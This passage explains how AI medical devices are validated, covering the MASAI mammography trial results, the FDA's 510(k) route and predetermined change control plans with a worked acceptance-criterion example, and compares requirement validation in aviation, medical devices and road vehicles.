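A model that stays accurate at every new hospital may still help no one, because doctors might already notice the cases it finds or the patients might need no treatment. International guidance that the FDA adopted in 2017 therefore separates *analytical validation*, which checks whether software turns its input into accurate output, from *clinical validation*, which checks whether that output achieves its intended purpose for the patients and type of care it is meant for. Clinical validation is closer to safety validation, but it does not always measure whether patients end up healthier.

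The clearest evidence of benefit comes from randomised trials. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists screened women for breast cancer either with AI support or by the usual method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) reported interim results for about 80,000 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and radiologists made 44 percent fewer readings with AI.

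Detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm and treating them can. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening. The trial's final results, published in 2026 for about 106,000 women, show 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This supports the claim that AI support is no worse by this measure, but doesn't establish whether it is better. Showing that AI support reduces deaths would take a larger and longer trial.

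Few devices have to meet this standard. Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a randomised trial. This is reasonable for software that only measures an organ more quickly, but for software that decides which patients a doctor sees first, equivalence to an earlier product is weak evidence of benefit if nobody measured the earlier product's benefit either.

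### Fixing the checks for later updates

A manufacturer that changes a device significantly normally has to ask the FDA for permission again. That is awkward for a model that its developers would like to retrain every few months. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, first issued in December 2024, recommends three parts:

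- a description of the planned modifications, such as retraining the model with images from a new type of scanner
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

The protocol contains the acceptance criteria. Suppose the plan for the pneumonia software requires each update to be tested on 1,000 new cases, with a lower 95 percent confidence limit of at least 90 percent on its detection rate. A retrained model detects 910 of the cases, or 91 percent, but the lower confidence limit is about 89.4 percent, so the update fails. The manufacturer can improve the model and test it on fresh cases, or ask the FDA to accept a different criterion. It cannot reduce the required minimum to 89 percent and release the update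 under the existing plan.

This is a stronger safeguard than a team's review of its own requirements, because someone outside the company sees the criterion before the result exists. It works only if the criterion is well chosen. If the plan required only that each version be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the originally approved version, or with a fixed limit, prevents this.

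The plan also cannot cover every reason to change a requirement. If a new treatment makes it important to find a milder form of pneumonia, a model can pass every planned test and still be inadequate. An update for a new purpose generally falls outside such a plan, so the manufacturer has to return to the FDA.

### Who has to show that the requirement is right

All three fields check both requirements and products, but they differ in who examines the requirements and how much they rely on each kind of evidence.

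| | Aviation | Medical devices in the US | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shows that the requirement is right | The applicant, with independent checks at levels A and B | The manufacturer | The vehicle engineers for allocated requirements; the AI team for refined ones |
| Who reviews this from outside | The aviation authority, before certification | The FDA, before sale for devices that need its permission | An approval authority under UN rules; nobody before sale under ordinary US rules |
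| When | Ideally before implementation, and again when requirements change | At the review of design inputs, then on the finished device | During refinement, with further evidence from vehicle tests |
| Main evidence | Tracing, analysis, modelling, tests and review | Tests in actual or simulated use, and clinical data where needed | Hazard analysis, simulation, track and road tests, and a safety argument |
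| Updates to a trained model | The applicant assesses the change and repeats the affected checks | The manufacturer can agree criteria with the FDA in advance | The manufacturer reassesses the change, usually by criteria it has set itself |

Aviation separates the two checks most clearly, because validating a requirement in aviation cannot mean testing the product. An aviation engineer therefore cannot claim validation from flight-test results alone. A medical-device or car project may record a good test of the finished product as validation without explaining why the requirement was right. Aviation's clearer definition has not produced better evidence about machine learning, though, since the published landing example omits requirement validation.

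Medical rules put more weight on actual use, which can reveal a requirement that every reviewer overlooked. Results from use are easier to check in medicine because a hospital can often find out later whether a patient really had pneumonia. A car company has to build its own record of the correct answers, for example by mapping the stop signs on its test routes.

Road-vehicle engineers could adopt the change control plan most easily. ISO/PAS 8800 already expects them to re-evaluate a system after changes, and a company could give an outside body the criteria for its next software release before testing it. If Waymo had done this before its August 2025 tests, an outsider would have had a chance to notice that the tests did not include a stationary school bus, although Waymo might still not have added one.

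Aviation's caution is harder to apply to driverless cars. The first issue of ED-324 would exclude any trained model whose failure calls for an assurance level above C, and aviation generally assigns a higher level to a failure that could kill even a few people. The failure of a driverless car's pedestrian detector could do that. Aviation can postpone using such critical models while it gains experience with less critical functions, but driverless cars already on the road depend on them.
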